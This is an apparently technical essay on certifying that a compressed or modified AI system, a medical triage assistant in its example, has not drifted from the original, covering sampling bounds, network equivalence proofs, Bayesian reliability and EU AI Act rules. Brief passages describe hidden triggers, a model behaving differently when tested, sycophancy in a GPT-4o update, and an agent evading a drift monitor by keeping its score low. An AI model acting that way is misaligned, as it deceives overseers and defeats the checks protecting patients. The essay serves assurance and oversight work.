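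Edward Moore proved a general result of this kind in 1956. It concerns machines with finitely many internal states, which an experimenter can send inputs to but can't open. Fields (2012), in *Bell’s Theorem from Moore’s Theorem*, explains the argument. After any finite series of experiments, the behaviour seen so far may be all that the machine can do, or it may belong to a larger machine with states that the experiments never reached. A lamp switch that works at every press looks the same for 1,000 presses as one that jams at press 1,001. Experiments can therefore show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. (If the experimenter knew that two machines had at most n states each, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs would reveal any difference. For a language model, n is astronomically large.)

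Fields stresses that scientists can still build models from what they have observed. Moore's theorem only rules out treating a model as complete on that evidence. Likewise, tests alone cannot justify a drift bound for every possible input.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers a system that keeps changing while its test set keeps growing. Test number t consists of the inputs 0 to t. Version t of the system responds correctly to exactly these inputs and incorrectly to all others. Every version therefore gets a perfect score on its own test but fails on the next input. The next test includes that input, but the next version handles it correctly. Gumbau Mezquita adds that such a sequence need not be likely to arise by accident. The example shows only that it is logically possible for a system to get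 a perfect score at every stage and still fail just outside the test.

The construction can defeat any test because the builder knows the test in advance and fits a version of the system to it. Suppose instead that the developer finishes the compressed triage assistant before the testers draw conversations at random. If its advice differs from the original's in 1% of conversations, there is about a 5% chance that a sample of 300 will contain no differences, and practically no chance that a sample of 30,000 will contain none.

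Gumbau Mezquita also proves, more broadly, that for every verifier that inspects finitely many inputs at each stage and accepts the system if all of those responses are correct, there is a sequence of unsafe versions that it always accepts. This proof, too, builds the versions from a known list of inspected inputs, so it doesn't cover inputs drawn at random after the versions are built. Under the theorem, a system is unsafe if it fails on even one of infinitely many inputs, whereas the triage certificate allows a missed emergency in 1 of 10,000 conversations.

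In another of the paper's constructions, the modification changes only the response to a single untested input. Because that input is rare, like the trigger phrase in the earlier example, the change barely raises the average miss rate, and a limit on the average still holds. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that whether a real system ever departs from the original in a way the tests miss is an empirical question.

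### What an average can hide

If the advice doesn't change in any of 30,000 randomly drawn conversations, the average rate of change is at most 0.01% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The limit within a group of patients is weaker. If the group accounts for a share w of all conversations and the average drift is at most d, the drift within the group can be as high as d/w, because all the changes might occur in that group. The shares in the table are invented.

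| Group | Share of conversations | Expected number in the test | Highest rate of changed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2% | 600 | 0.5% |
| Pregnant patients | 0.5% | 150 | 2% |
| Patients with a rare heart condition | 0.01% | 3 | 100% |
| Children, if the test left them out | 2% | 0 | 100% |

The last row could describe a hospital that keeps children's records in a separate database, which the testers forgot to include. The bound of 0.01% would then apply only to conversations about adults, though nothing in the test results would look unusual. The compressed assistant could give changed advice in every conversation about a child, which would bring the drift over all conversations to 2.01%, about 200 times the stated limit.

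Such a failure can occur without bad luck or an adversary. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) studies systems in which an AI component proposes new versions of a monitoring rule. For example, a rule might require staff to record an intervention within a set time after a patient's oxygen alarm. The designer marks some alarms as protected, such as those that must be escalated under the clinical protocol. In the paper's synthetic experiments, the AI component ranked new rules by their predicted overall success and had no access to the success rate for protected cases. It could therefore propose rules that did well overall but failed on protected cases.

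A hospital can easily meet an overall response target even if staff never respond on time to a small group of alarms. Suppose the hospital requires on-time responses to 90% of alarms, and 5% of alarms are protected. If staff respond on time to 98% of the other alarms and to none of the protected ones, the overall rate is still 93.1%.

Lanotte proposes certifying the protected group separately as well as the whole. This can take a lot of data, because a random sample needs about 1/w observations to include one from a group of share w. If 2% of conversations are about children, testers would need a random sample of 1.5 million to collect 30,000 of them, so drawing directly from children's records requires far less data. Testing many groups also increases the chance that at least one passes by luck. With 100 groups and 95% confidence in all the results together, each group needs about 76,000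 conversations without a change to support a limit of 0.01%, instead of 30,000.

Even then, somebody has to decide which groups to test. Any finite sample misses some groups, and the set of all untested conversations is one of them. Lanotte advises designers to protect the cases where the requirement matters for safety, even if those cases are rare and hard to sample. For the triage assistant, clinicians should choose these cases, because they know, for example, that a fever means something different in a newborn than in an older patient.

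### When use differs from testing

Leaving out children is one example of a test whose input distribution differs from that in use. Let D(x) be the frequency of input x in the test, U(x) its frequency in use, and c(x) the probability that the two systems give different advice for x. The drift in the test and in use is then

d_test = Σₓ D(x) · c(x)  and  d_use = Σₓ U(x) · c(x)

The difference between them is the sum of (U(x) − D(x)) · c(x). Since c(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the systems always disagree on the inputs that have become more common and never disagree on the rest. In that case the difference equals the total variation distance between the two input distributions, so

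d_use ≤ d_test + TV(D, U)

If the test contains only conversations about adults and is otherwise representative, the total variation distance is exactly 0.02, the share of conversations that are about children. With a tested drift of 0.01%, the formula again gives 2.01%.

The other bound uses the factor that Usama and Qadir apply to changed decisions. If no input is more than B times as common in use as in the test, then U(x) ≤ B · D(x) for every x, and adding up over all inputs gives

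d_use ≤ B · d_test

The tested drift determines which bound is tighter. If chest pain rises from 2% to 6% of conversations and everything else becomes slightly rarer, the total variation distance is 0.04 and B is 3.

| Drift in the test | Limit from total variation | Limit from the factor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.01% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 6% | 6% |
| 10% | 14% | 30% |

The factor is far better for the small drifts that a triage certificate needs. If some inputs in use never occur in the test, no such factor exists for all inputs together, but the certifier can assume the worst case for the missing inputs and apply the factor to the rest. If the test also left out children, the limit in the first row would be 2% + 0.03% = 2.03%.

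B and the total variation distance are hard to estimate in practice. Patients rarely type the same message twice, so testers can only compare the frequencies of broad categories, such as chest pain. Grouping inputs this way can hide differences but never adds any. If phone users more often describe chest pain as an elephant sitting on them, a comparison by category will not show this shift, even though the compressed assistant may not handle that wording. Estimates from categories therefore give only lower limits, not the upper limits that the formulas need.

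Both formulas also apply to the original's miss rate if c(x) is the probability of a miss. But that rate can change even when patients' messages don't. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that the correct answers to the same inputs can change, and that monitoring the inputs alone can't reveal this. If a new infection turns a mild rash into a warning sign, the original and the compressed assistant may both keep telling patients with a rash to stay at home. The drift between them is still zero, but both now miss emergencies.

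### Changes where nobody looked

The statistical calculations assume that the test conversations were chosen independently of the modification. If the developer knows the test conversations, or built the modified system from similar data, the system's behavior may differ from the original's mostly on inputs the test doesn't cover.

This can happen by accident. If a developer calibrates the compression on text from the same adult records as the drift test, the compressed assistant may be less faithful for children than for adults. Li and colleagues cite evidence of similar effects in training. In one study, models that performed equally well on data like their training data behaved differently in stress tests that imitated real use. In another, agents could still navigate a changed environment, but they pursued something that had accompanied the reward in training instead of the intended goal.

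Tuning the model to pass the test makes the problem worse. Suppose the compressed assistant gives changed advice in 30 of 10,000 test conversations. The developer trains it on those 30 until it gives the original advice, and a rerun of the same test finds no changes. By the rule of three, the drift would now be at most 0.03%. But if the training fixed only those 30 cases, a fresh sample of 10,000 conversations would still turn up about 30 changes, a drift of about 0.3%, which is ten times the claimed limit.

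Trying many versions has a similar but milder effect, even with a new sample for each, because every harmful version has its own chance of passing by luck. If the developer reports only the version that passed, the certifier sees an apparently perfect result.

A modified system can also contain a hidden trigger, a rare input that causes behaviour ordinary tests are very unlikely to reveal. Or the system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it does in use. Both possibilities matter most when the model is capable or the developer is untrusted.

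The selection gap is probably the most serious of the three, because it can invalidate a drift bound without leaving any sign in the data. A certifier can notice a missing group by asking how the testers drew the sample. To notice a selection effect, the certifier also needs to know how the developer made the modification, how many versions they tried, and who had seen the test conversations beforehand.

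### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had passed its pre-release checks. According to OpenAI, these covered safety, skills such as mathematics and coding, and the reactions of a small number of users. Expert testers also tried the model by hand. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

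More test inputs of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations. The testers had suitable outputs but no score for sycophancy. A general measure of drift might have shown a large change in the model's replies, but OpenAI meant the update to change them, so that result would not have been alarming.

The trial was also subject to a selection effect, because it measured users' approval, which the reward based on their ratings had trained the model to win. It was therefore poor evidence that the model had not learned to please users too much. OpenAI also reported that each change in the update had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI gave this explanation after the fact, and outsiders can't easily check how much each change contributed.

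### Two claims that records cannot rule out drift

Two papers from 2026 argue that certain records of an AI system's behaviour can't show that the system has not drifted. Neither uses "drift" to mean a difference between two versions. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, a system drifts when the goal it pursues departs from the one an authorised person or institution set. The record it considers contains every input, state, output and log entry that the system can read.

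The central proposition assumes that two possible runs of the system leave exactly the same record, although the system drifted in only one of them, and that the monitor can read only that record. The monitor must then give the same verdict on both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. In the paper's example, a coding agent has to update a particular service, which it reaches through an alias. If the alias secretly points to a different service that responds identically, the agent updates the wrong one and its log shows no error. Reliable information about where the alias points would reveal the mistake.

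The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the main question is whether such a pair of runs exists. Li and colleagues say this must be established for each deployment. Such a pair is plausible for missed emergencies. Two patients, one with a strained muscle and the other having a heart attack, may type the same words and get the same advice to rest. A monitor that reads only the transcripts cannot tell which patient the assistant failed, so a certifier needs clinicians or later medical records to measure the original system's miss rate.

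The proposition is less of a problem for a drift bound between two versions. Testers can run both systems on the same message and tell from the two replies whether the advice differs, without outside information. The record doesn't settle what would happen with untested messages, but the proposition only restates that logical gap. It also rules out only a monitor that is right about every possible run. According to the paper's supplement, sampling designs, reference labels and assumptions about the distribution can still support useful statistical guarantees for narrower kinds of drift.

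Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every system in a sufficiently broad class, whether the system will keep its goal forever. Their proof uses systems that run an arbitrary program and switch goals if the program ever stops. Deciding whether such a system keeps its goal would mean deciding whether the program ever stops, which Turing showed no algorithm can do for all programs. The result doesn't rule out certifying a particular system, and they note that simulation can check the systems in their proof for any fixed number of steps.

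The paper concludes more broadly that human judgment is indispensable for AI systems that serve people. Its formal results don't establish this, because the missing information could come from a sensor or a database rather than a person. The conclusion depends on a separate argument that only people or institutions may set and revise these systems' goals.

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, considers software that checks an agent's actions and raises a flag if one breaks a fixed rule, such as a ban on certain tools. When the operator admits the agent, they also have a wider idea of acceptable behaviour, for example how often the agent should use risky tools. The main theorem states that whether the agent still behaves acceptably in this wider sense can't be determined from the flag. The proof gives an acceptable and an unacceptable sequence of actions, neither of which breaks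 a rule. Neither raises the flag, so nothing calculated from the flag alone can tell them apart.

The theorem assumes that the checker examines actions one at a time and has no information about the wider idea of acceptable behaviour. The proof also needs the assumption, missing from the theorem, that acceptable behaviour involves more than following the rules. If the operator only required the agent to avoid forbidden tools, the flag would be enough to determine whether the agent's behaviour was acceptable.

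In a simulation, low-risk tools fell from 72% of an agent's actions to 26%, while medium-risk tools rose from 20% to 70%. The rule-checker flagged nothing, but this was certain from the start because none of the tools available to the agent was on the forbidden list. The simulation illustrates the theorem but does not show how often rule-checkers miss drift in practice.

Fernandez also describes a way to detect such drift, which compares the agent's later actions with a summary of its behaviour saved at admission and never updated. The resulting score combines the change in how often the agent uses each tool, the average risk of its actions, and the length of its chains of delegation. In the simulation, the drift began at step 50 and the score crossed the alarm level of 0.20 at step 256. The approved behaviour had scored 0.15 and the drifted behaviour reached only 0.22, so this score leaves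 little room between normal and abnormal behaviour. A detector that compared the agent with its own recent past gave a strong signal at first, but the signal weakened as the drifted behaviour became the baseline.

The theorem therefore concerns a one-bit flag, and a full log with a fixed baseline can reveal much of what the flag leaves out. Fernandez's claim elsewhere in the paper that the result shows full observability is unachievable goes further than the proof. Still, comparison with a fixed baseline can also miss drift. Fernandez acknowledges that an agent could drift while deliberately keeping its score low. A triage agent could also send the same share of patients to hospital as before but choose the wrong ones, and a comparison of tool frequencies would show no change.

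### Claims with a stated sampling frame

These results still allow an ordinary statistical claim if the testers state the sampling frame, the population from which they drew the sample. For the compressed triage assistant, the claim could be, "With 95% confidence, the urgency advice differs from the original's in at most 0.01% of conversations with adults in this hospital's records from January to June." The testers would add that they drew 30,000 conversations at random after the developer had finished the compressed version, and that they ran both systems with the clinic's settings.

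The claim doesn't cover every possible message, so Moore's theorem and the growing test sets don't contradict it. Anyone who wants to use the assistant for children can also see from the claim that the test provides no evidence about children. Without the frame, a claim of "at most 0.01% drift" could lead readers to assume that it covers everybody.

A stated frame doesn't guarantee that the claim will hold next winter. Lanotte has the same reservation about certified rules, since two streams of events can be identical up to the present and then diverge. Extending a certificate into the future requires assuming that the probability of success remains stable. This assumption is easier to examine for two fixed versions of the triage assistant than for a hospital ward, where staff and procedures also change. As long as nobody alters either version or its settings, the probability that the two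 give different advice in a given conversation stays the same, and only the mix of conversations can change. If no conversation becomes more than three times as common in winter, the limit of 0.01% rises to 0.03%.

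## Proofs and assumptions that reach beyond the tests

Testing on a random sample bounds the average drift over the population the sample was drawn from. A claim about every input in some region, or about a miss rate far lower than the tests alone can support, needs other information, which can come from the weights of the two systems, an assumption about how smooth or complex they are, or the original's operating record.

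### Proving that two networks agree

With both sets of weights, a verifier (a program that proves statements about a network) can cover all the inputs in a region at once. The region is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input number. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use two definitions of equivalence over such a region:

- **ε-equivalence:** for every input in the region, the outputs of the two networks differ by less than ε.
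- **Top-1 equivalence:** for every input in the region, both networks give their highest score to the same option.

Two systems can produce close scores but give different advice, or produce very different scores but give the same advice. If the original scores the emergency department at 2.00 and a GP at 1.99, and the modified system swaps them, each score changes by only 0.01 but the advice changes. If the modified system instead doubles every score, the scores change a lot but the advice stays the same.

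A proof of top-1 equivalence means the flip rate is zero throughout the region, whatever the input distribution. If both systems always give their top choice, they miss the same emergencies there, and the certifier doesn't need a representative sample to measure drift.

To prove ε-equivalence, ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, two tools that Paulsen and colleagues published in 2020, pass the difference between the networks through the layers, alongside the values themselves. Working out each network's output range separately and comparing the two ranges gives very loose limits, because this leaves out the fact that both networks receive the same input.

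For example, take a network with two neurons in a row and an input x between 0 and 1. In the original, the first neuron multiplies x by 2.03 and the second multiplies the result by 1.52. Compression rounds these weights to 2 and 1.5. Each neuron also replaces negative results with 0, an operation called ReLU. The original's output lies between 0 and 3.0856 and the modified network's between 0 and 3, so the ranges alone would allow a difference of more than 3. Following the difference gives a much better limit:

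1. Both networks receive the same x, so the difference starts at 0.
2. At the first neuron, the weights differ by 0.03 and x is at most 1, so the values differ by at most 0.03.
3. At the second neuron, the weights differ by 0.02 and multiply a value of at most 2.03, which adds at most 0.0406. The modified weight of 1.5 also multiplies the earlier difference of 0.03, which gives 0.045. The total is at most 0.0856.

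This is also the true maximum, reached at x = 1. In general, each layer follows the rule

new difference = (weight difference) · (original's value) + (modified weight) · (earlier difference)

ReLU never increases a difference, but it makes the calculation inexact when a neuron is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. At such neurons, ReluDiff uses fixed numerical limits, while NeuroDiff uses tighter limits that vary linearly. The errors still build up from layer to layer. If the final limit is too loose, the verifier can split the region in half and check each part separately.

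The method depends on small weight differences. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) recommend it for shortening weights from 32 to 16 bits, but note that it performs worse as the differences grow and does not work for networks with different structures. Compressing the triage assistant from 16 to 4 bits changes the weights far more than that. For pruned networks, later tools replace the removed neurons with zeros so that the layers match again.

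### Why these proofs stay small

The 2021 paper also proves that establishing ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, and the 2024 paper proves the same for top-1 equivalence. A counterexample is therefore easy to check once found, but every known method that can always prove none exists takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the networks in the worst case. The difficulty comes from the ReLU neurons. Each is either active or inactive, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns of activity. Many practical cases are much easier than the worst case because verifiers can rule out most patterns in groups.

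Top-1 equivalence is also hard to prove over a large region, because the original's two best options are usually almost tied somewhere in it, and any change in the weights can reverse their order there. For example, if the original's top option leads by 0.001 at some input, limiting the difference between the two systems' outputs to 0.01 does not rule out a reversal. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference between the two systems did not help to prove top-1 equivalence, and argue that no better way of representing the difference would fix this.

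They therefore propose a weaker property, which requires the same decision only where the original's confidence is at least δ. A network's confidence comes from the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. If the top option has probability δ or more, its score leads every other score by at least ln(δ / (1 − δ)). At δ = 0.99, the lead is at least about 4.6. If no score changes by more than 2.2, the lead shrinks by at most 4.4, so the decision stays the same.

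For this property, their tool VeryDiff certified 327% more benchmark cases than α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster. The property doesn't cover patients about whom the original was unsure, and they may be the ones most at risk. A clinic that runs only the compressed assistant can't identify these patients, because the condition depends on the original's confidence. Testers can at least estimate how common they are by running the original on a random sample.

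The networks in published equivalence proofs are small. An early method for comparing networks with different structures worked on pairs with 84 ReLU neurons in total. The ACAS Xu networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, a common benchmark, have 300 neurons each. In *SimCert*, Li and colleagues applied NeuroDiff to a pruned image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons, which seems to be near the largest size such tools have handled. That classifier has about 23 million weights, roughly 1/300 as many as a language model with 7 billion. The proof also covered only changes to 30 pixels of a given image.

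Language models bring difficulties besides size. Their layers involve more than multiplication and ReLU, and Li and colleagues leave transformers, the usual design for language models, to future work. It is also unclear which region a proof should cover. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers. A small box around the numbers for one patient's message may contain no other message that a person could write, in which case a proof for the box would cover only that message and many inputs that never occur.

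### Agreement on most of a region

SimCert requires the two networks to agree to within ε on only a share γ of the region, such as 99.99%. Like NeuroDiff, it tracks the difference through both networks to get lower and upper limits on the final difference, each a linear function of the input. It then treats the input as random and calculates how often these limits can go beyond ±ε.

For this last step, earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only how widely a quantity can range. Compression usually causes differences that vary little, so SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes the variance σ² into account. If M is the largest possible distance from the mean, the chance of exceeding the mean by t or more is at most

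exp( −t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3) )

Li and colleagues illustrate this with an input x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The difference between the networks lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and they agree when it is no larger than ε = 0.5 in either direction. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees agreement on 13.9% of the region and Bernstein's on 23.6%. With only one input, the share can also be worked out directly. The upper limit never exceeds 0.43, and the lower limit is below −0.5 only when x is below −0.556, so the networks agree on at least 78% of the region. Bernstein's inequality therefore improves on Hoeffding's, but it can still guarantee much less agreement than the limits allow.

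On all 45 ACAS Xu networks, SimCert gave a narrower range for the share of agreement than the Hoeffding method, especially for small ε. In the other tests, Li and colleagues measured the certified radius, which is how far the selected pixels can move from a given image, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the guarantee fails. On two networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, SimCert's radius at γ = 99.99% was 53% and 44% larger than the Hoeffding method's. The table shows the results for the large classifier, trained on small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

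| Share pruned | Tolerance ε | Radius, all inputs (NeuroDiff) | Radius, 99.99%, Hoeffding | Radius, 99.99%, SimCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Giving up 0.01% of the region increased the radius by 9–20%. The radius doesn't shrink steadily with more pruning because the tolerance grows too. This would be a poor trade for the triage assistant, since 0.01% is its entire certified miss rate.

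The more serious problem is that γ is a share of volume, not of the inputs that occur in use. SimCert's calculation treats the input numbers as independent, but neighbouring pixels in real photographs are usually similar. In high dimensions, real inputs can easily fit into a tiny part of the volume. Suppose a system takes 100 numbers, each between 0 and 1, and in practice all of them stay between 0.05 and 0.95. The real inputs then lie in a box with 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 0.0027%, of the volume. A certificate for 99.99% of the volume would allow the two systems to disagree on every real input.

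A certifier could multiply the share of volume by the factor B from the previous section to get a limit on the share of real inputs. B is the most times more common any input can be in use than in the test, and here the "test" spreads inputs evenly over the region. If all the real inputs lie in that small box, B is at least 38,000, so 0.01% of the volume becomes a limit of more than 100%.

### Assuming that the difference is smooth

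Testers who can't analyse the weights can still extend their results if they assume that nearby inputs give similar results. Suppose the difference between the two systems' outputs changes by at most L when no input number changes by more than 1. If every input in the region is within a distance r of a tested one, then

largest difference anywhere ≤ largest tested difference + L · r

For inputs between 0 and 1, testers can divide each range into five equal parts and test the centre of every cell. No input is then more than 0.1 from a tested one. If L is 0.5 and the largest tested difference is 0.02, the difference is at most 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.07 everywhere. This bound rules out large drift even in small groups of inputs that a random sample could miss.

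This approach can require too many tests. Trying every combination of five values for each of 10 inputs takes 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, tests. With 100 inputs it takes 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, which no computer could run. If real inputs vary in only a few independent ways, far fewer tests are enough, but someone has to know those ways and justify the claim that no real input departs from them.

The value of L also needs justification. Tests can give only a lower bound on L, because the steepest change may lie between two tested inputs, as it would with a hidden trigger. Calculating L from the weights runs into the same difficulties as verification. Following the difference between the two networks helps here too. In the two-neuron example, the difference is 0.0856 · x, so L is 0.0856. Adding the networks' separate limits would give 6.09, about 70 times as much.

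The assumption is doubtful for the triage assistant, because a single added word can rightly reverse the advice. The approach suits systems with a few physical inputs, such as a controller that reads temperature and pressure.

### Assuming a limited number of states

Moore's objection to testing was that a machine may have states that no experiment has reached. If the certifier can assume that the modified system has at most m states, a finite set of tests can settle whether it behaves like the original. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 described how to construct such a set, now known as the W-method. The original must be a known machine with n states, none of them redundant, and both machines must respond predictably and return to their starting state on command. Each test then has three parts:

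1. A sequence of inputs that takes the original to one of its states. The tests together include such a sequence for every state.
2. Any sequence of up to m − n + 1 further inputs. The tests try all of them.
3. A sequence from a set W, chosen so that any two states of the original respond differently to at least one sequence in the set.

The second part is long enough to reach any extra states, and the third checks whether the machine has arrived where it should. If the modified system passes every test, it gives the same outputs as the original for input sequences of any length. For deterministic machines like these, this means the two are bisimilar. The lamp switch that jams at press 1,001 would need about 1,000 states to keep count, so an assumed limit of 100 states excludes it, while a limit of 2,000 would make the tests long enough to catch it.

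Suppose the original has 20 states and accepts 10 inputs. If the modified system has no more states than the original, about 3,800 tests are enough. Each extra state that the certifier allows multiplies this number by about 10, so five extra states require up to 380 million tests.

A language model has far too many states for the W-method, as it does for computing a bisimulation metric. The method may be more useful for the ordinary software around the model. The triage service might have a program that decides when to ask another question, show the advice or call a nurse. If that program has 20 states and the developer rewrites it, the W-method can show that the new version follows the same rules, provided that somebody can justify the limit on the new version's number of states.

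### Using the original's record

The last route uses the operating history of the original. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, combine it with a stated confidence that the replacement is no worse. Their calculation needs three things:

1. Confidence of 1 − α that the original's failure rate is at most p.
2. Confidence of c that the modified system's failure rate is no higher than the original's.
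3. The number n of random tests that the modified system has passed without a failure.

An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which here means specifying how plausible the assessor finds every possible pair of failure rates. Hardly anyone could justify such detailed beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference instead uses the worst result from all the priors consistent with the two confidence statements.

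The worst prior has a simple form. At least w = c − α of the assessor's belief must fall on cases where both statements are true, because the doubts about them add up to at most 1 − c + α. In those cases the modified system fails at a rate of at most p, and the worst prior sets it at exactly p. The remaining belief goes to some higher rate z. If z were close to 1, a few passed tests would rule it out, and if it were close to p, it would do little harm. The most damaging z lies in between:

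expected failure rate ≤ max over z of [ w·p·(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − w)·z·(1 − z)ⁿ ] / [ w·(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − w)·(1 − z)ⁿ ]

In one of their illustrative cases, the assessor is 99% confident that the original fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands and 90% confident that the replacement is no worse, so w is 0.89. Before any tests, the replacement's expected failure rate could be as high as 11.1%. After 10 tests without a failure it is at most 0.51%, and after 1,000 it is at most 0.104%. More tests can't bring this bound below 0.1%, because both statements would still be true if both systems failed at exactly that rate.

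More knowledge about the original can remove this floor. If the assessor also gives it a 50% chance of never failing, 10,000 tests without a failure lower the limit to 0.0037%. Assuming that 50% chance may be reasonable for a simple program that shuts down a nuclear reactor, but not for a language model, which will occasionally miss an emergency.

### What the record is worth for the triage assistant

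Suppose the certifier is 95% confident that the original misses at most 1 emergency in 10,000 conversations, and wants 95% confidence that the compressed assistant misses at most 2 in 10,000. The same reasoning applies, except that the worst prior now puts the remaining belief just above 2 in 10,000. The table shows how many conversations the clinicians would have to check, at three minutes each, without finding a miss.

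| Confidence that the compressed assistant is no worse | Conversations needed | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31,400 | 1,570 |
| 90% | 12,100 | 605 |
| 95% | 7,500 | 375 |
| 99% | 1,900 | 95 |
| Ordinary test, original's record not used | 15,000 | 750 |

The record saves work only if the certifier is at least 86% confident that compression did no harm. Below that, the conservative calculation requires more tests than the rule of three. The comparison is rough, since Bayesian confidence is a degree of belief and the rule of three describes how often a testing procedure errs. Most of the saving therefore comes from the certifier's opinion about the compression, which needs good justification.

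Littlewood and colleagues show that using the assessor's beliefs about the original's failure rate as the prior for the replacement is too optimistic, even if the replacement is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, the conservative limit after 100,000 passed tests is 2.6 failures in 100,000 demands, while reusing the prior gives 0.9. Reusing the prior means assuming that if the original was poor, the replacement may be equally poor, in which case the tests would expose it. In the worst case, the replacement has improved on a poor original just enough to pass the tests, but not enough to be good.

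A longer record for the original can also increase the testing that the new version needs. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, count the failure-free runs of both versions. In three of their examples, with 95% confidence that the new version is no worse and a target of at most 1 failure in 100 million runs, the new version needs the fewest tests when the old one has a record of about 500 million runs, and needs more as that record grows further. This happens because the stated beliefs allow the new version to be worse precisely when the old one is excellent, and a very long record makes an excellent old version more likely. An assessor who thinks this combination is far-fetched has to state that belief explicitly and give evidence for it.

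All of these figures assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that this assumption can make the results extremely optimistic. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first, so 10,000 tests in a row provide no more information than one. Testers can reduce the problem by randomly drawing conversations from different patients and restarting the assistant for each conversation.

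### Where confidence in "no worse" could come from

Engineers can sometimes argue for this confidence from the design. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor, so that the new version can fail only where the old one did. For the triage assistant, the monitor could be a program that can make its advice more urgent but never less. Confidence could then be very high but not complete, because connecting the two programs might introduce a new fault.

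Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure for the chance that repaired software is no worse than the original, because programmers who fix a fault succeed more often than they make things worse. This reasoning doesn't apply to compression, since the triage assistant has almost no errors for a random change to correct. The chance that the compressed assistant is no worse, in the strict sense, may therefore be well below 50%.

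A developer could instead point to earlier compressions. If 50 assistants compressed by the same method had all turned out no worse than their originals, the certifier could claim with 95% confidence that this holds for at least 94% of such compressions. But clinicians would need to have measured the miss rates of all 50 pairs very precisely, and the next assistant would have to resemble the earlier ones. Such resemblance is easy to overestimate. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused Ariane 4's inertial platform in the mistaken belief that the new rocket would be no more demanding.

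A drift bound states that the compressed assistant's miss rate is at most d higher than the original's, which is a weaker claim but easier to support. The same calculation works with p + d in place of p. Suppose p and d are both 1 in 10,000, each with 95% confidence, and the certifier treats these figures as degrees of belief. Then w is 0.90, the same confidence that the carry-over argument gives in a limit of 2 in 10,000 before any new clinical checks. If the clinicians then check about 7,500 conversations and find no miss, the certifier can be 95% confident in a limit of 3 in 10,000. Without the original's record and the drift bound, they would need to check about 10,000 conversations.

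## Modified AI systems in current law and certification rules

The law that requires an assessment partly determines whether a certifier may accept a drift bound instead of a new full assessment. The EU and US rules below cover AI systems that change after approval. None of them sets a numerical limit on how far behaviour may change, but the US rule lets a manufacturer propose one and have it approved in advance.

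### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or as medical devices. Before selling one, the provider (usually its developer) must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. An independent body assesses some systems, while providers assess the rest themselves.

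Under Article 3(23), a change made after a system goes on the market is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment. A hospital that makes such a change becomes the provider in law and takes over the provider's duties.

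Under the Act, the modified system must therefore meet the requirements itself, and the original matters mainly as a record of what the first assessment covered. Compression could change the wording of nearly every reply from the triage assistant without affecting compliance. The Act also sets no maximum miss rate. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. A provider that declares at most 1 missed emergency in 10,000 conversations has chosen a figure that works somewhat like a legal threshold.

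A drift bound could serve as evidence that a change has not affected compliance, but that may not be enough. *Recital 128*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, covers any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. With a bound of 0.01% on changed urgency advice, the provider can argue that compression did not affect accuracy much, but it can hardly argue that compression could not have done so. Recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles, so the narrower wording of Article 3(23) may prevail.

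The bound might also help when a modification counts as substantial. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, traces the concept of substantial modification to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of the product that the modification leaves unaffected. The triage assistant's provider could use a drift bound on urgency advice to argue that the clinicians' 30,000 conversations still count, and run new tests only on other matters, such as drug doses. The Blue Guide is not binding and covers products in general, so assessors may not accept this argument for a language model.

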